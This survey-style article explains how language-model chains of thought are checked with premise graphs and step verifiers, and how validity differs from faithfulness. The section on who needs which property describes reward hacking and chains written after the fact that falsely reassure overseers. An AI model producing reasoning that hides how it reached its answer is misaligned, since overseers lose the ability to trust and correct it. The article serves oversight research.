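# Checking language-model reasoning with premise graphs and verifiers, and what the checks show about faithfulness

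## Two questions about a written chain of reasoning

A chain of thought, or chain, is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives its final answer. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and everything it has already written becomes part of the input for the next piece. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the approach, described a chain as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer". Users got a model to write one by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares writing a chain to a school exercise in which pupils must show how they reached their answer. Newer "thinking" models write a long chain before they respond, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025)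 credits these models with many recent gains in performance.

Chains tend to make answers more accurate, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, explains why. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of operations in sequence, however hard the problem is. By writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, the model can carry on for as many steps as the problem needs. A chain can therefore help produce an answer. This doesn't mean every chain does, since on an easy problem the model may reach the answer in a single pass and write out the steps anyway.

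Written reasoning is also useful because a person or another program can check it. One family of methods links each step to the earlier statements it depends on and passes these links to a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects steps. The verifier can be a language model with suitable instructions, a trained scoring model, or a logic solver.

### A small example

Pens cost 3 dollars each and a notebook costs 5. Mia buys 4 pens and a notebook and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Suppose a model writes this chain and answers "3 dollars":

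- Step 1: 4 × 3 = 12.
- Step 2: A notebook costs 2 dollars more than a pen.
- Step 3: 12 + 5 = 17.
- Step 4: 20 − 17 = 3.

A step is one unit of a chain, usually a sentence or a line, that makes one claim or calculation. Real chains are seldom numbered this neatly. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that simple rules split the text at sentence ends or blank lines, and that the size of the resulting steps varies with the format of the model's training data. If the model had written "12 + 5 = 17, so she gets 3 back" on one line, a single verdict would have to cover two calculations. Step 2 is true and follows from the prices, but no later step uses it.

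We can ask two questions about this chain. Does each step follow from the problem and the steps before it? Did the model actually use these steps to reach 3 dollars? These questions need different evidence, and both are separate from whether 3 dollars is the right answer.

### Valid steps, sound chains and right answers

The terms for judging whether steps follow come from logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. In a chain of reasoning, a step's premises are the earlier steps or parts of the question that it needs, and the step is valid if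 it follows from them, whether or not they are true. A chain is sound if its starting premises are true and every step is valid, so the answer it leads to must be right.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the model misreads the notebook's price as 4 dollars. It writes 12 + 4 = 16 and 20 − 16 = 4. Every step is valid, but the chain is unsound and the answer is wrong. Now suppose the model instead swaps two figures and has Mia buying 3 pens at 4 dollars each. It writes 3 × 4 = 12, and the remaining sums are the same as in the correct solution. This chain is also unsound, but it reaches the right answer, 3.

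Steps in ordinary language rarely meet the logician's standard exactly. Step 4 gives Mia's change only if she buys nothing else and the shop adds no tax, two assumptions that nobody writes down. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has the same problem, which some logicians fix by adding the missing premise. Research on language models defines validity even more loosely. Lee and Hockenmaier found that work on factual and commonsense questions usually treats a step as valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it, while work on mathematics and logic puzzles more often uses "valid" to mean that the step is correct.

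The choice can change a grade a good deal. Suppose a chain starts with the error 4 × 3 = 14, then continues with 14 + 5 = 19 and 20 − 19 = 1, with the remark about the notebook unchanged. Only the multiplication fails to follow from its premises, so three of the four steps are valid. A grader who requires every figure to be true of Mia's purchase would accept only the remark about the notebook.

How often do right answers come with bad steps? Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with labelled errors, where the share reached 51.8 percent on olympiad-level problems. More recent models give a milder picture, at least in physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answering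 every question in numbered steps. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the labels. In the end 130 solutions had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with a false step somewhere. (The models and problems differ from ProcessBench's, so the two figures do not make a trend.)

Most of those 24 errors did little harm. Eight were either in exploratory passages or corrected before the model reached its conclusion, seven were in supplementary claims, as an error in step 2 would be, and seven were calculation or algebra errors that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls and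 answered "down", which is also right for the frequency because the added mass lowers it.

Judgements of the steps can unintentionally become judgements of the answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer in view. Seeing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step. In a further test with seven of the models, the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified correct one. Flagging fell by 66 percentage points compared with certifying the true answer, though the solutions were unchanged. A verifier given the answer may check the steps much less than its score suggests.

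### Whether the chain produced the answer

A chain is faithful if the reasoning it states is what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* defines faithfulness as the extent to which the stated steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model employs. Some papers use "faithful" for text that sticks to its source, which is a different property. The idea of degrees goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), that a strict pass or fail is unrealistic and of little practical use. A yes-or-no version is still the easiest way to see how a chain can be valid but unfaithful, or the reverse. The table omits the remark about the notebook because it is the same in every case.

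| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3. Answer: 3. The model works out 17 from the 12 it wrote, and 3 from the 17. | 4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3. Answer: 3. The model recalls the answer from a copy of the problem in its training data and writes the steps around it. |
| **Invalid** | 4 × 3 = 14; 14 + 5 = 19; 20 − 19 = 1. Answer: 1. The model gets the multiplication wrong and works on from the 14. | 4 × 3 = 14; 14 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3. Answer: 3. The model recalls the answer and writes two wrong sums on the way to it. |

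The two chains in the top row are the same text, so any verifier that looks only at the text must treat them alike. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene, for example by changing the 12 in step 1 to 13 and letting the model continue. If the model works from its steps, it should write 18 and answer 2. If it recalled the answer, it will probably still give 3. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, draw the same contrast between a rule that recomputes from the edited figure and a rule that copies an unchanged cue. Both rules get the original problem right and differ only after the edit. The pair is an illustration, not a record of how any model behaved, and real tests are messier (a model might notice the planted error and correct it). The edit also has to fall on a step that affects the answer. Changing the 2 in step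 2 should not change the answer, even when the chain is perfectly faithful.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions of logic, general fact, mathematics and biology. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with a right answer unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with a wrong answer faithful. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the labels rest on signs in the text, such as skipped steps. Over half of the unfaithful cases went into a category for steps with no genuine connection to the question or the answer, which overlaps heavily with invalidity. The counts are decent evidence that a right answer is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, but weaker evidence about how the models reached their answers.

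Pan and Pan had stronger evidence on that, because they used arithmetic tasks for which a program can compute what the answer should become after an edit. In their main run, with the model GLM-5.3 and a sample of 1,000, the share of answers that changed as they should was 7.4 percentage points higher among tasks the model had first answered correctly than among all tasks. So right answers and reliance on the chain tend to go together. Some of the link may come from difficulty, since differences in the number of operations account for 42.8 percent of the gap. The rest of the gap has no settled explanation.

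### Who needs which property

Researchers mostly use step checks to grade and train models. They can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, guide a search through possible next steps, or provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores highly. The form of the reward affects which errors remain. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) rewarded only for its steps often produced chains that were plausible line by line but contradicted themselves overall. When rewarded only for the final answer, it made derivation and arithmetic mistakes. Combining the two rewards led to fewer catastrophic errors, though it is unclear how much of this applies to much larger models.

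For these purposes, validity matters most. Someone who wants a correct worked solution can use a sound chain however the model produced it, just as a proof holds regardless of who wrote it or why.

By contrast, people who read chains to oversee a model want to learn what it is doing and what it will do next. If Mia pays with a 50-dollar note instead, a reader who trusted the four steps would expect the answer 33, but a model that had recalled its answer might well say 3 again. The danger is greater with reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by means its designers did not intend. The output looks acceptable even though the process behind it is not, so a tidy chain that had no part in that process could falsely reassure the people overseeing the model. Clinical use raises a similar problem. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* concludes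 that no checklist for completeness and correctness can replace a test of faithfulness, because a model can satisfy both criteria even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

### Measuring the two separately

Nwadike and colleagues turn this separation into a reporting standard. At their Level 0 a paper gives only the accuracy of final answers. At Level 1 it also shows the chains but does not test them, which they regard as weak evidence, since a model may write a chain to justify an answer it already had. At Level 2 a verifier tests every step, and the paper reports two rates. Suppose there are *N* problems. For problem *j*, let *s*ⱼ be the share of steps in the chain that pass, and let *c*ⱼ be 1 if every step passes and 0 if any step fails. The step validity rate (SVR) averages *s*ⱼ over all the problems, and the verified solution rate (VSR) averages *c*ⱼ:

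$$\mathrm{SVR}=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_N}{N}\qquad \mathrm{VSR}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_N}{N}$$

A chain with one bad step among several good ones still adds to SVR but adds nothing to VSR. For the original shop chain and the one that starts with 4 × 3 = 14, the shares of steps that pass are 1 and 0.75, so SVR is 0.875 and VSR is 0.5. The gap between the two rates widens as chains get longer. If each step had a 98 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, a 50-step chain would pass as a whole only about 36 percent of the time.

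Neither rate bears on faithfulness. As the guide puts it, "a valid-looking trace can still be non-causal". The authors therefore recommend a further measure, the intervention faithfulness rate (IFR), wherever it is feasible. The experimenter picks a set of edits *I*ⱼ to steps that should matter, and records *f*ⱼ,ᵢ as 1 if edit *i* changes the answer in the expected way and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{IFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i\in I_j}f_{j,i}$$

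In Mia's chain, one edit could change the 12 to 13, and another could change the 17 to 18. Either edit should lower the answer to 2. Both cells in the top row of the table have a VSR of 1, but the IFR would be 1 for the model that works from its steps and 0 for the model that recalls the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that chains are worth grading even if they are often unfaithful. In their view, faithfulness should be measured and improved, and its absence in some chains is no reason to discard the rest. That seems right, but their order of priority is more debatable. They make validity the core of Level 2 and faithfulness an addition to it, because validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. This makes sense for comparing how well models reason, but oversight can hardly do without the test of faithfulness.

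A validity rate also depends on the verifier's accuracy. The guide prefers mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treats a language model's verdict as weaker evidence. For example, 55 percent of the 237 physics solutions contained no false step according to the reference labels. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight models in that study, flagged so many solutions when it worked without the answers that its verdicts would have put the figure at about 5 percent.

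## Turning a chain into a premise graph

Checking step 4 of Mia's chain, "20 − 17 = 3", requires identifying where the 20 and the 17 came from. Chains seldom include this information, so researchers redraw the chain as a premise graph, in which each step is a node and an arrow runs from each premise to the step it supports. Every arrow runs from earlier to later text, so the graph cannot contain a cycle.

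### What counts as a premise

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is just enough to verify it. With the whole set, a verifier can check the step. Without any one member, it cannot. Write *s*ᵢ for the step and *P*ᵢ for its premises, and let *F* be 1 if a verifier can check the step from the set it receives and 0 if it can't:

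$$F(s_i\mid P_i)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(s_i\mid P_i\setminus\{s_j\})=0\ \text{ for every } s_j\in P_i$$

The authors call the left-hand condition verifiability and the right-hand one minimality. They call a chain with its premises attached a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. The formula includes only earlier steps as premises, but the authors tell models to treat the question as step 0, so it can be a premise too.

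With the answer added as a last node, the graph of Mia's chain looks like this:

```
Question ──┬──> Step 1 (12) ──> Step 3 (17) ──> Step 4 (3) ──> Answer
           ├──> Step 2 (notebook costs 2 dollars more than a pen)
           ├──> Step 3
           └──> Step 4
```

Step 3 uses the 12 from step 1 and the notebook's price from the question. Step 4 uses the 17 from step 3 and the 20-dollar note from the question. No arrow leaves step 2, so it is an off-path step, meaning that no sequence of arrows leads from it to the answer.

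The arrows depend on how we read the steps. "12 + 5 = 17" needs step 1 and the question as premises only if we read it as the claim that Mia's pens and notebook together cost 17 dollars. Read literally, it is true arithmetic and needs no premises.

### Where the definition gets difficult

If "verify" means showing that a step follows, no set of premises can verify a false step, such as the 4 × 3 = 14 that starts the chain, and the step that most needs checking has nothing to check it against. The definition still works if "verify" means settling whether the step is right, because the question gives the price and the number of pens, which are enough to show that 14 is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues' wording fits this reading, since they ask for premises that make the step's correctness verifiable. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), who draw a directed hypergraph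 to measure dependence, ask instead for earlier steps from which the new one can be derived, and strictly speaking, a miscalculation has no such set.

Even on the more forgiving reading, someone has to guess how the model arrived at a step. If step 3 read "15 + 5 = 20", the 15 might be a miscopied 12 from step 1 or the result of redoing the multiplication incorrectly. The graph should have an arrow from step 1 to step 3 only if the model was copying.

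A step can also have two different minimal sets of premises. Suppose the model had worked out the total a second time, as 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 17, before subtracting. Step 4 would then follow from the question together with either total. Mukherjee and colleagues write as if each step had one set of premises, while Liu and colleagues' definition picks one set when there are several. An ordinary graph with arrows from both totals can't show that step 4 needs only one of them. If one total were wrong, step 4 would seem to rest on a mistake even though the other total still supported it.

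*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) avoids this by keeping each set of premises together as a hyperedge, a single arrow with several starting points. It then compares several chains for the same problem and merges two hyperedges only if both their premises and their conclusions match in meaning. A claim that different chains derive from different premises can therefore keep each set of premises as separate support.

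Indirect premises complicate the minimality rule. Step 4 uses the 17, which came from the 12, but minimality rules out an arrow from step 1 to step 4 because a verifier that has step 3 doesn't need step 1. However, the verifier could also do without step 3, since the question contains every figure needed to redo the whole calculation and confirm that the change is 3 dollars. By that reasoning, the question would be the only premise of every correct step, and the graph would show no dependencies between steps.

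The definition therefore needs a limit on how much the verifier may work out for itself. Mukherjee and colleagues set one by prompting for the earlier steps that the new step "directly relies on", and Liu and colleagues require the step to be "locally derivable". *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt, which instructs the model to list only direct dependencies, give each a confidence between 0 and 1, and leave out any below 0.3. None of these wordings specifies how large a direct step may be, so two careful readers can still disagree about what counts as one.

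### Two ways to extract the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of using a language model to find the premises of each step. The aggregative method uses one query per step. The model receives the question, the chain so far and the next step, and lists all the premises of that step. The dyadic method uses one query per pair of steps to determine whether the earlier step is a premise of the later one.

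The dyadic (pairwise) method soon needs far more queries than the aggregative method as chains get longer. If the question counts as a possible premise, Mia's four steps need four queries with the aggregative method and ten with the dyadic method. A chain of 100 steps needs 100 queries or 5,050. The total amount of text in the aggregative queries still grows with roughly the square of the chain's length, because each query includes the chain so far.

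### How well models find premises

To test the methods, the researchers built PERL, a dataset of 607 chains with labels for premises and errors. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and two training sets, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the chains. 203 chains reach the right answer and 214 reach a wrong one. The other 190 were correct chains before GPT-4o inserted a mistake and adjusted the later steps to match.

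OpenAI's o1-preview then labeled the premises of every step, and these labels serve as the reference. Two of the authors checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in four, usually because o1-preview had listed an extra step as a premise. This is reassuring, but 71 samples are too few to rule out an error rate above 10 percent.

The paper scores each model by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the premises a model names that also appear in the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference premises that the model finds. With one query per step, the results for GSM8K and MATH were as follows, in percent:

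| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 89 | 51 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 98 | 70 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 95 | 73 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 86 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 94 | 69 | 90 |

GPT-4o found 94 percent of the premises on GSM8K and 90 percent on MATH, and Llama 3.1 70B found even more. The larger model in each family has a recall roughly 8 to 32 points higher than the smaller one. Precision is lower. On MATH, about three in ten of the premises GPT-4o named were not in the reference labels. Some of these may be defensible, because a model is penalized for choosing a different minimal set of premises from o1-preview's.

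All these models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the chains are easy to map. The graphs average 7.3 steps, and the longest path through them averages 6.0, so most are close to a straight line. A program that always named the question and the previous step as premises might score well on chains like these. The figures are therefore weak evidence about chains with hundreds of steps and several abandoned attempts.

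The pairwise method cost more and performed worse. The researchers compared the two methods on GSM8K with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, separately for chains with right answers, wrong answers and inserted mistakes. The pairwise method had lower precision in five of the six comparisons. It also had lower recall in every comparison except GPT-4o on right-answer chains, where recall rose from 94 to 99 percent but precision fell from 89 to 75. For GPT-4o-mini on chains with inserted mistakes, recall fell from 87 to 54 percent.

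Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to indirect premises, which the models often accepted as direct ones. Judging premises in pairs makes this mistake easy. A model asked whether step 1 supports step 4 can recognize that the 12 is relevant to the answer, but the question doesn't prompt it to check whether step 3 already supplies what step 4 needs. Minimality is a property of the whole set of premises, so a model can't judge it one pair at a time. It can't judge verifiability that way either, since step 3 needs both step 1 and the question.

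### Missing premises and extra ones

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the more important score because a missing premise can make a step unverifiable and affect later steps that rely on it, whereas an extra premise leaves the step verifiable. Suppose the extraction misses the arrow from step 1 to step 3. A verifier given only the question and "12 + 5 = 17" has no source for the 12 and may reject a correct step. If step 1 were wrong, step 3 would be an accumulation error, meaning that it follows from its premises but inherits a mistake from one of them. Without the arrow, nothing in the graph would connect step 3 to the mistake.

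By contrast, an unnecessary arrow from step 1 to step 4 gives the verifier one more line to read. The larger models' results support this view. The premises they extracted had modest precision, yet the models identified errors about as accurately with these premises as with the reference ones.

Extra arrows still cause problems. An arrow from step 2 to step 3 would make the remark about the notebook part of the argument, and any mistake in it would then count against the answer. For finding off-path steps, precision matters nearly as much as recall. Extra premises can also distract the verifier, as an earlier method showed.

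### Premises the model cites while writing

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents that method, Natural Program, which is designed to make the model name its premises as it goes. The model first restates the problem as a numbered list. For Mia's problem, #1 might be the price of a pen, #2 the price of the notebook, #3 what she buys, #4 the banknote she pays with and #5 the question. Each step then begins with its own number and the numbers of the statements it uses, so the first multiplication would open with "#6 (by #1 #3)". The researchers got GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to use this format by putting one or two worked examples in the prompt.

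They then had the same model verify chains from six tasks, with 50 valid and 50 faulty chains for each. When it read a whole chain at once, it approved nearly everything, and its accuracy was 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Checking one step at a time, with all the earlier statements still visible, raised accuracy to 57 percent. Showing it only the premises cited for each step raised accuracy to 69 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, so the exact accuracies matter less than the gain from removing irrelevant text.

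There was no gain on one task, Last Letters, in which the model joins the last letters of a list of words. Each step builds on all the steps before it, so citing premises does not let the verifier ignore any of them.

Models can also cite the wrong premises for a correct step. In one problem from the study, March had 0.81 inches of rain and April had 0.35 inches less. The model correctly wrote 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the statement about the difference. A verifier given only that statement has no source for the 0.81, so it rejects the step. Ling and colleagues count such rejections as successes because the reasoning as written is faulty. However, discarding chains with right answers slightly lowered final-answer accuracy.

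A second model that reconstructed the premises afterwards would probably list both statements about the rainfall, and the step would pass. That result is better for someone who only wants to know whether the subtraction is correct, but it hides a mistake the first model made about its own argument. Still, reconstruction has a large practical advantage. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that Natural Program requires models to write in a special format, whereas a second model can add premises to a chain in any style.

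### Long chains

Modern reasoning models produce chains of dozens or hundreds of sentences, many of which make no claim. For example, "Let me check that again" may change the course of the solution, but it contains nothing for a verifier to test.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, adapt PARC's method to such chains. They first split the text into sentences. GPT-5 then labels each sentence by its function, such as making a plan, recalling a fact, computing or expressing doubt, and decides whether it makes a checkable claim. Only sentences that do are included in the graph. For each of these, GPT-5 is given the preceding text and identifies the premises, using a prompt closely based on PARC's. The researchers tested this on 13 chains with 2,030 sentences in total. The filter removed about two-fifths of the sentences, leaving 1,171.

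They chose PARC's method because of its 90 percent recall, but that figure comes from chains of about seven steps. Their evaluation scores the errors they found, not the graph's links between steps, so it doesn't show whether recall stays that high on longer chains.

It does show how arrows can spread a false alarm. The full system, which combines the graph with web searches and a logic solver, found 80 percent of the errors, compared with 66 percent for a simpler GPT-5 prompt. But only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43 percent for the simpler prompt. About 44 percent of the false alarms had spread from earlier steps. In one chain, the fact-checker wrongly took a related claim as evidence against an early statement about sums of consecutive integers, and the system flagged 18 sentences in a row as a result. Such cascades can happen even when every arrow is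 correct, because correct arrows also pass on wrong verdicts. Chen and colleagues accept this trade-off, since their interface lets a person trace a run of flags back to its source and dismiss them together.

Other methods reduce the amount of text or the number of queries. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes one that limits the possible premises to earlier steps on the current main line of reasoning and a few from the ends of other branches. The method in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) collects claims from the text in chunks, then looks for support once for each distinct claim, so a claim that appears five times needs only one search. Shorter candidate lists can miss premises, however. If a model returns to a figure from the middle of an abandoned attempt, that figure may not be on the list.

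In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a graph of logical support alone leaves out too much of a long chain, including its planning and self-checking. Their graphs keep these passages and use 14 kinds of arrow. One kind leads from a plan to the step that carries it out, and another from a claim to a later step that contradicts it. The graphs are still sparse. Those for QwQ-32B's chains on competition mathematics problems averaged about 456 nodes, but the average number of arrows into a node stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 across all models and tasks. Each step in a long chain seems to need only a little of what came before, which should make it easier to check steps one at a time.

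### What an arrow means

An arrow from step 1 to step 3 means that a reader judged that the 12 helps to justify the 17. Readers can agree quite closely on such judgements. When pairs of people annotated the same 31 chains for Lee and colleagues, their agreement on which nodes were connected, and how, reached 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators had detailed definitions and worked from the same division of the text into nodes.

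Models are less consistent. The best automatic annotator in the same study scored 0.65 on a combined measure of precision and recall that counted an arrow as correct only if it was also the right kind. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compares reasoning graphs that a Gemini model and a GPT model drew for the same 6,550 problems. The two graphs had the same number of steps for only 46.7 percent of the problems, and the same depth for about two thirds. These models also chose the steps themselves, which leaves more room for disagreement than in PERL, where the steps are fixed.

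Better annotators would make the graphs describe the text more reliably, but the arrows would still be based on the text alone. A model that recalled Mia's change and wrote the four steps to fit it would get the same graph as a model that used those steps to work it out.

An arrow in a premise graph records only the support a reader can infer between steps. Lee and colleagues compared such arrows with measurements of how strongly one step affects a later one inside the model, and found that the measured dependencies did not reflect the structure of the text. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish the support a reader can infer from the dependence shown by a model's behaviour.

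## Checking each step against its premises with a language model

Once a chain has a premise graph, a language model can judge each step with only the relevant earlier text in view. Mukherjee and colleagues do this in three stages:

1. The model reads the step on its own and decides whether any arithmetic or algebra in it is wrong. A step without a calculation passes.
2. The model reads the step together with the question and the step's premises, and decides whether the step follows from them. Its instructions are to assume that the premises are correct.
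3. A program follows the arrows of the graph. If a step passed both tests but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an accumulation error.

A step that fails either of the model's two tests is a native error, meaning that it is wrong in itself. Suppose Mia's chain starts with 4 × 3 = 14 and the model works on from there to an answer of 1 dollar. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the method gives these labels:

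| Step | Calculation alone | Against its premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 4 × 3 = 14 | Fails | Either result leads to the same label | Native error |
| 2: A notebook costs 2 dollars more than a pen | Passes (nothing to calculate) | Passes, given the prices in the question | Correct |
| 3: 14 + 5 = 19 | Passes | Passes, given the 14 from step 1 and the notebook's price | Accumulation error |
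| 4: 20 − 19 = 1 | Passes | Passes, given the 19 from step 3 and the 20-dollar note | Accumulation error |

Step 4 depends on step 3, which passed both tests. Step 4 is still an accumulation error, because Mukherjee and colleagues call a step correct only if its premises are correct too. Step 2 comes after the mistake but doesn't depend on it, so it is still labeled correct. Someone correcting the chain would know to fix the multiplication and redo two sums whose logic is fine.

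The model's two tests catch different mistakes. If step 1 were right and step 3 read "15 + 5 = 20", the calculation would pass, but the step would contradict its premise, which gives 12 rather than 15. The third stage can only carry forward errors that the first two stages have found. If the model misses the error in 4 × 3 = 14, steps 3 and 4 also pass, and the whole chain is judged correct.

### How much the premises help

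Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models on PERL, their set of 607 labelled chains. In the baseline, a model received the question, all the earlier steps and definitions of the error types, and chose a label for the next step. In the new method, the same model first found the premises and then went through the three stages. The researchers merged calculation and logic errors when scoring because models often confused the two, which left three labels: correct, native error and accumulation error. The table gives the average percentage of steps with the right label.

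| Model | GSM8K, all earlier steps | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, all earlier steps | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 | 69.7 | 56.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.6 | 79.4 | 65.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 72.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

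Most of the gains are large, but the averages seem to give chains with right answers less weight than chains with mistakes. If right-answer, wrong-answer and planted-error chains counted equally, the gain on GSM8K would shrink from 10.5 to 7.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11.3 to 8.1 for GPT-4o. The reference labels came from o1-preview and are somewhat noisy. Two authors checked 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

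The new method improved the labelling of accumulation errors most. On GSM8K chains with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 12 percent of these errors correctly in the baseline and 57.5 percent with the new method, while GPT-4o went from 13.2 to 44.9 percent. Accuracy on native errors rose less, from 60.9 to 75.3 percent for Llama and from 48.2 to 55.1 percent for GPT-4o.

Part of the jump may come from how errors were labeled. A baseline model got no credit if it flagged 14 + 5 = 19 but called it a native error, whereas the new method assigns the accumulation label by rule. The new method still misses many accumulation errors, and better premises would probably not help much. Llama found 55.6 percent of them with the reference premises, slightly fewer than with its own. Missed native errors are a more likely cause. Llama missed about a quarter of those, and each miss can cause the method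 to overlook every later step that inherits the mistake.

### More false alarms

The stricter method also rejects more good steps. On MATH chains with right answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 77.9 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.6 to 91.8. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell the most, from 90.6 to 51.0 percent, which is why its overall score on MATH is lower with premises than without them. The effect on GSM8K was smaller, and GPT-4o improved slightly.

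The baseline's high scores on good steps overstate its ability to check reasoning, because models tend to approve whatever they are given. Given all the earlier steps, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled every step correctly in the GSM8K chains with right answers, but only 41 percent of steps in those with wrong answers. A verifier that approved everything would produce much the same pattern. Removing irrelevant text makes models mark steps as wrong more often, and the larger models do so more accurately.

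Mistakes that GPT-4o had planted in correct chains were easier to find than mistakes that arose naturally. On GSM8K with premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7 percent of steps correctly in chains with planted mistakes and 65.2 percent in chains with natural ones. Every other model showed the same pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that tests with planted mistakes can make verifiers look better than they are.

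### Checking blocks of steps

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, regard premise extraction as the fragile part of this approach, at least for loosely written prose. Their method orders the chain so that each piece comes after whatever it depends on, then checks the pieces in turn and stops at the first failure. It would stop at step 1 of Mia's faulty chain and leave the rest unchecked. A piece can be one step or a block of several. The user also decides whether the verifier sees only a piece's direct premises or everything that has passed so far.

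Suppose steps 3 and 4 form one block. The verifier can check both sums in one query, and nobody has to establish that step 4 depends on step 3, because the query includes both. But if the block fails, the verdict doesn't show which sum is wrong, and the model has more to examine at once. Both problems get worse as blocks grow. At the extreme, one block holds the whole chain, and that kind of check approved nearly everything in Ling and colleagues' study. Smaller blocks locate mistakes precisely, but only if the text divides cleanly into steps and the verifier gets the premises it needs.

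Fang and colleagues tested the smallest version on number triangles. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each later row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number is left. A program produced 500 triangles of each size and gave each a 50 percent chance of containing a wrong digit. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. It is low if either share is low, so a verifier can't score well by accepting everything.

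With eight starting numbers, a triangle contains 28 sums. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read them all at once and 98.1 when it checked each sum with only the two numbers above it. With two starting numbers there is only one sum, and the two methods scored about the same, at 99.6 and 98.7. A calculator could check these sums perfectly, so the test is mainly useful for showing how much a long input can hurt a verifier that can do each check on its own.

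For ordinary solutions, the researchers used ProcessBench. They treated each paragraph as a block and checked it with all the earlier approved paragraphs in view. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B's F1 was 60.7 when it read whole solutions and 75.2 with this method, while PARC scored 66.5. On olympiad problems, the method raised F1 from 48.9 to 62.2.

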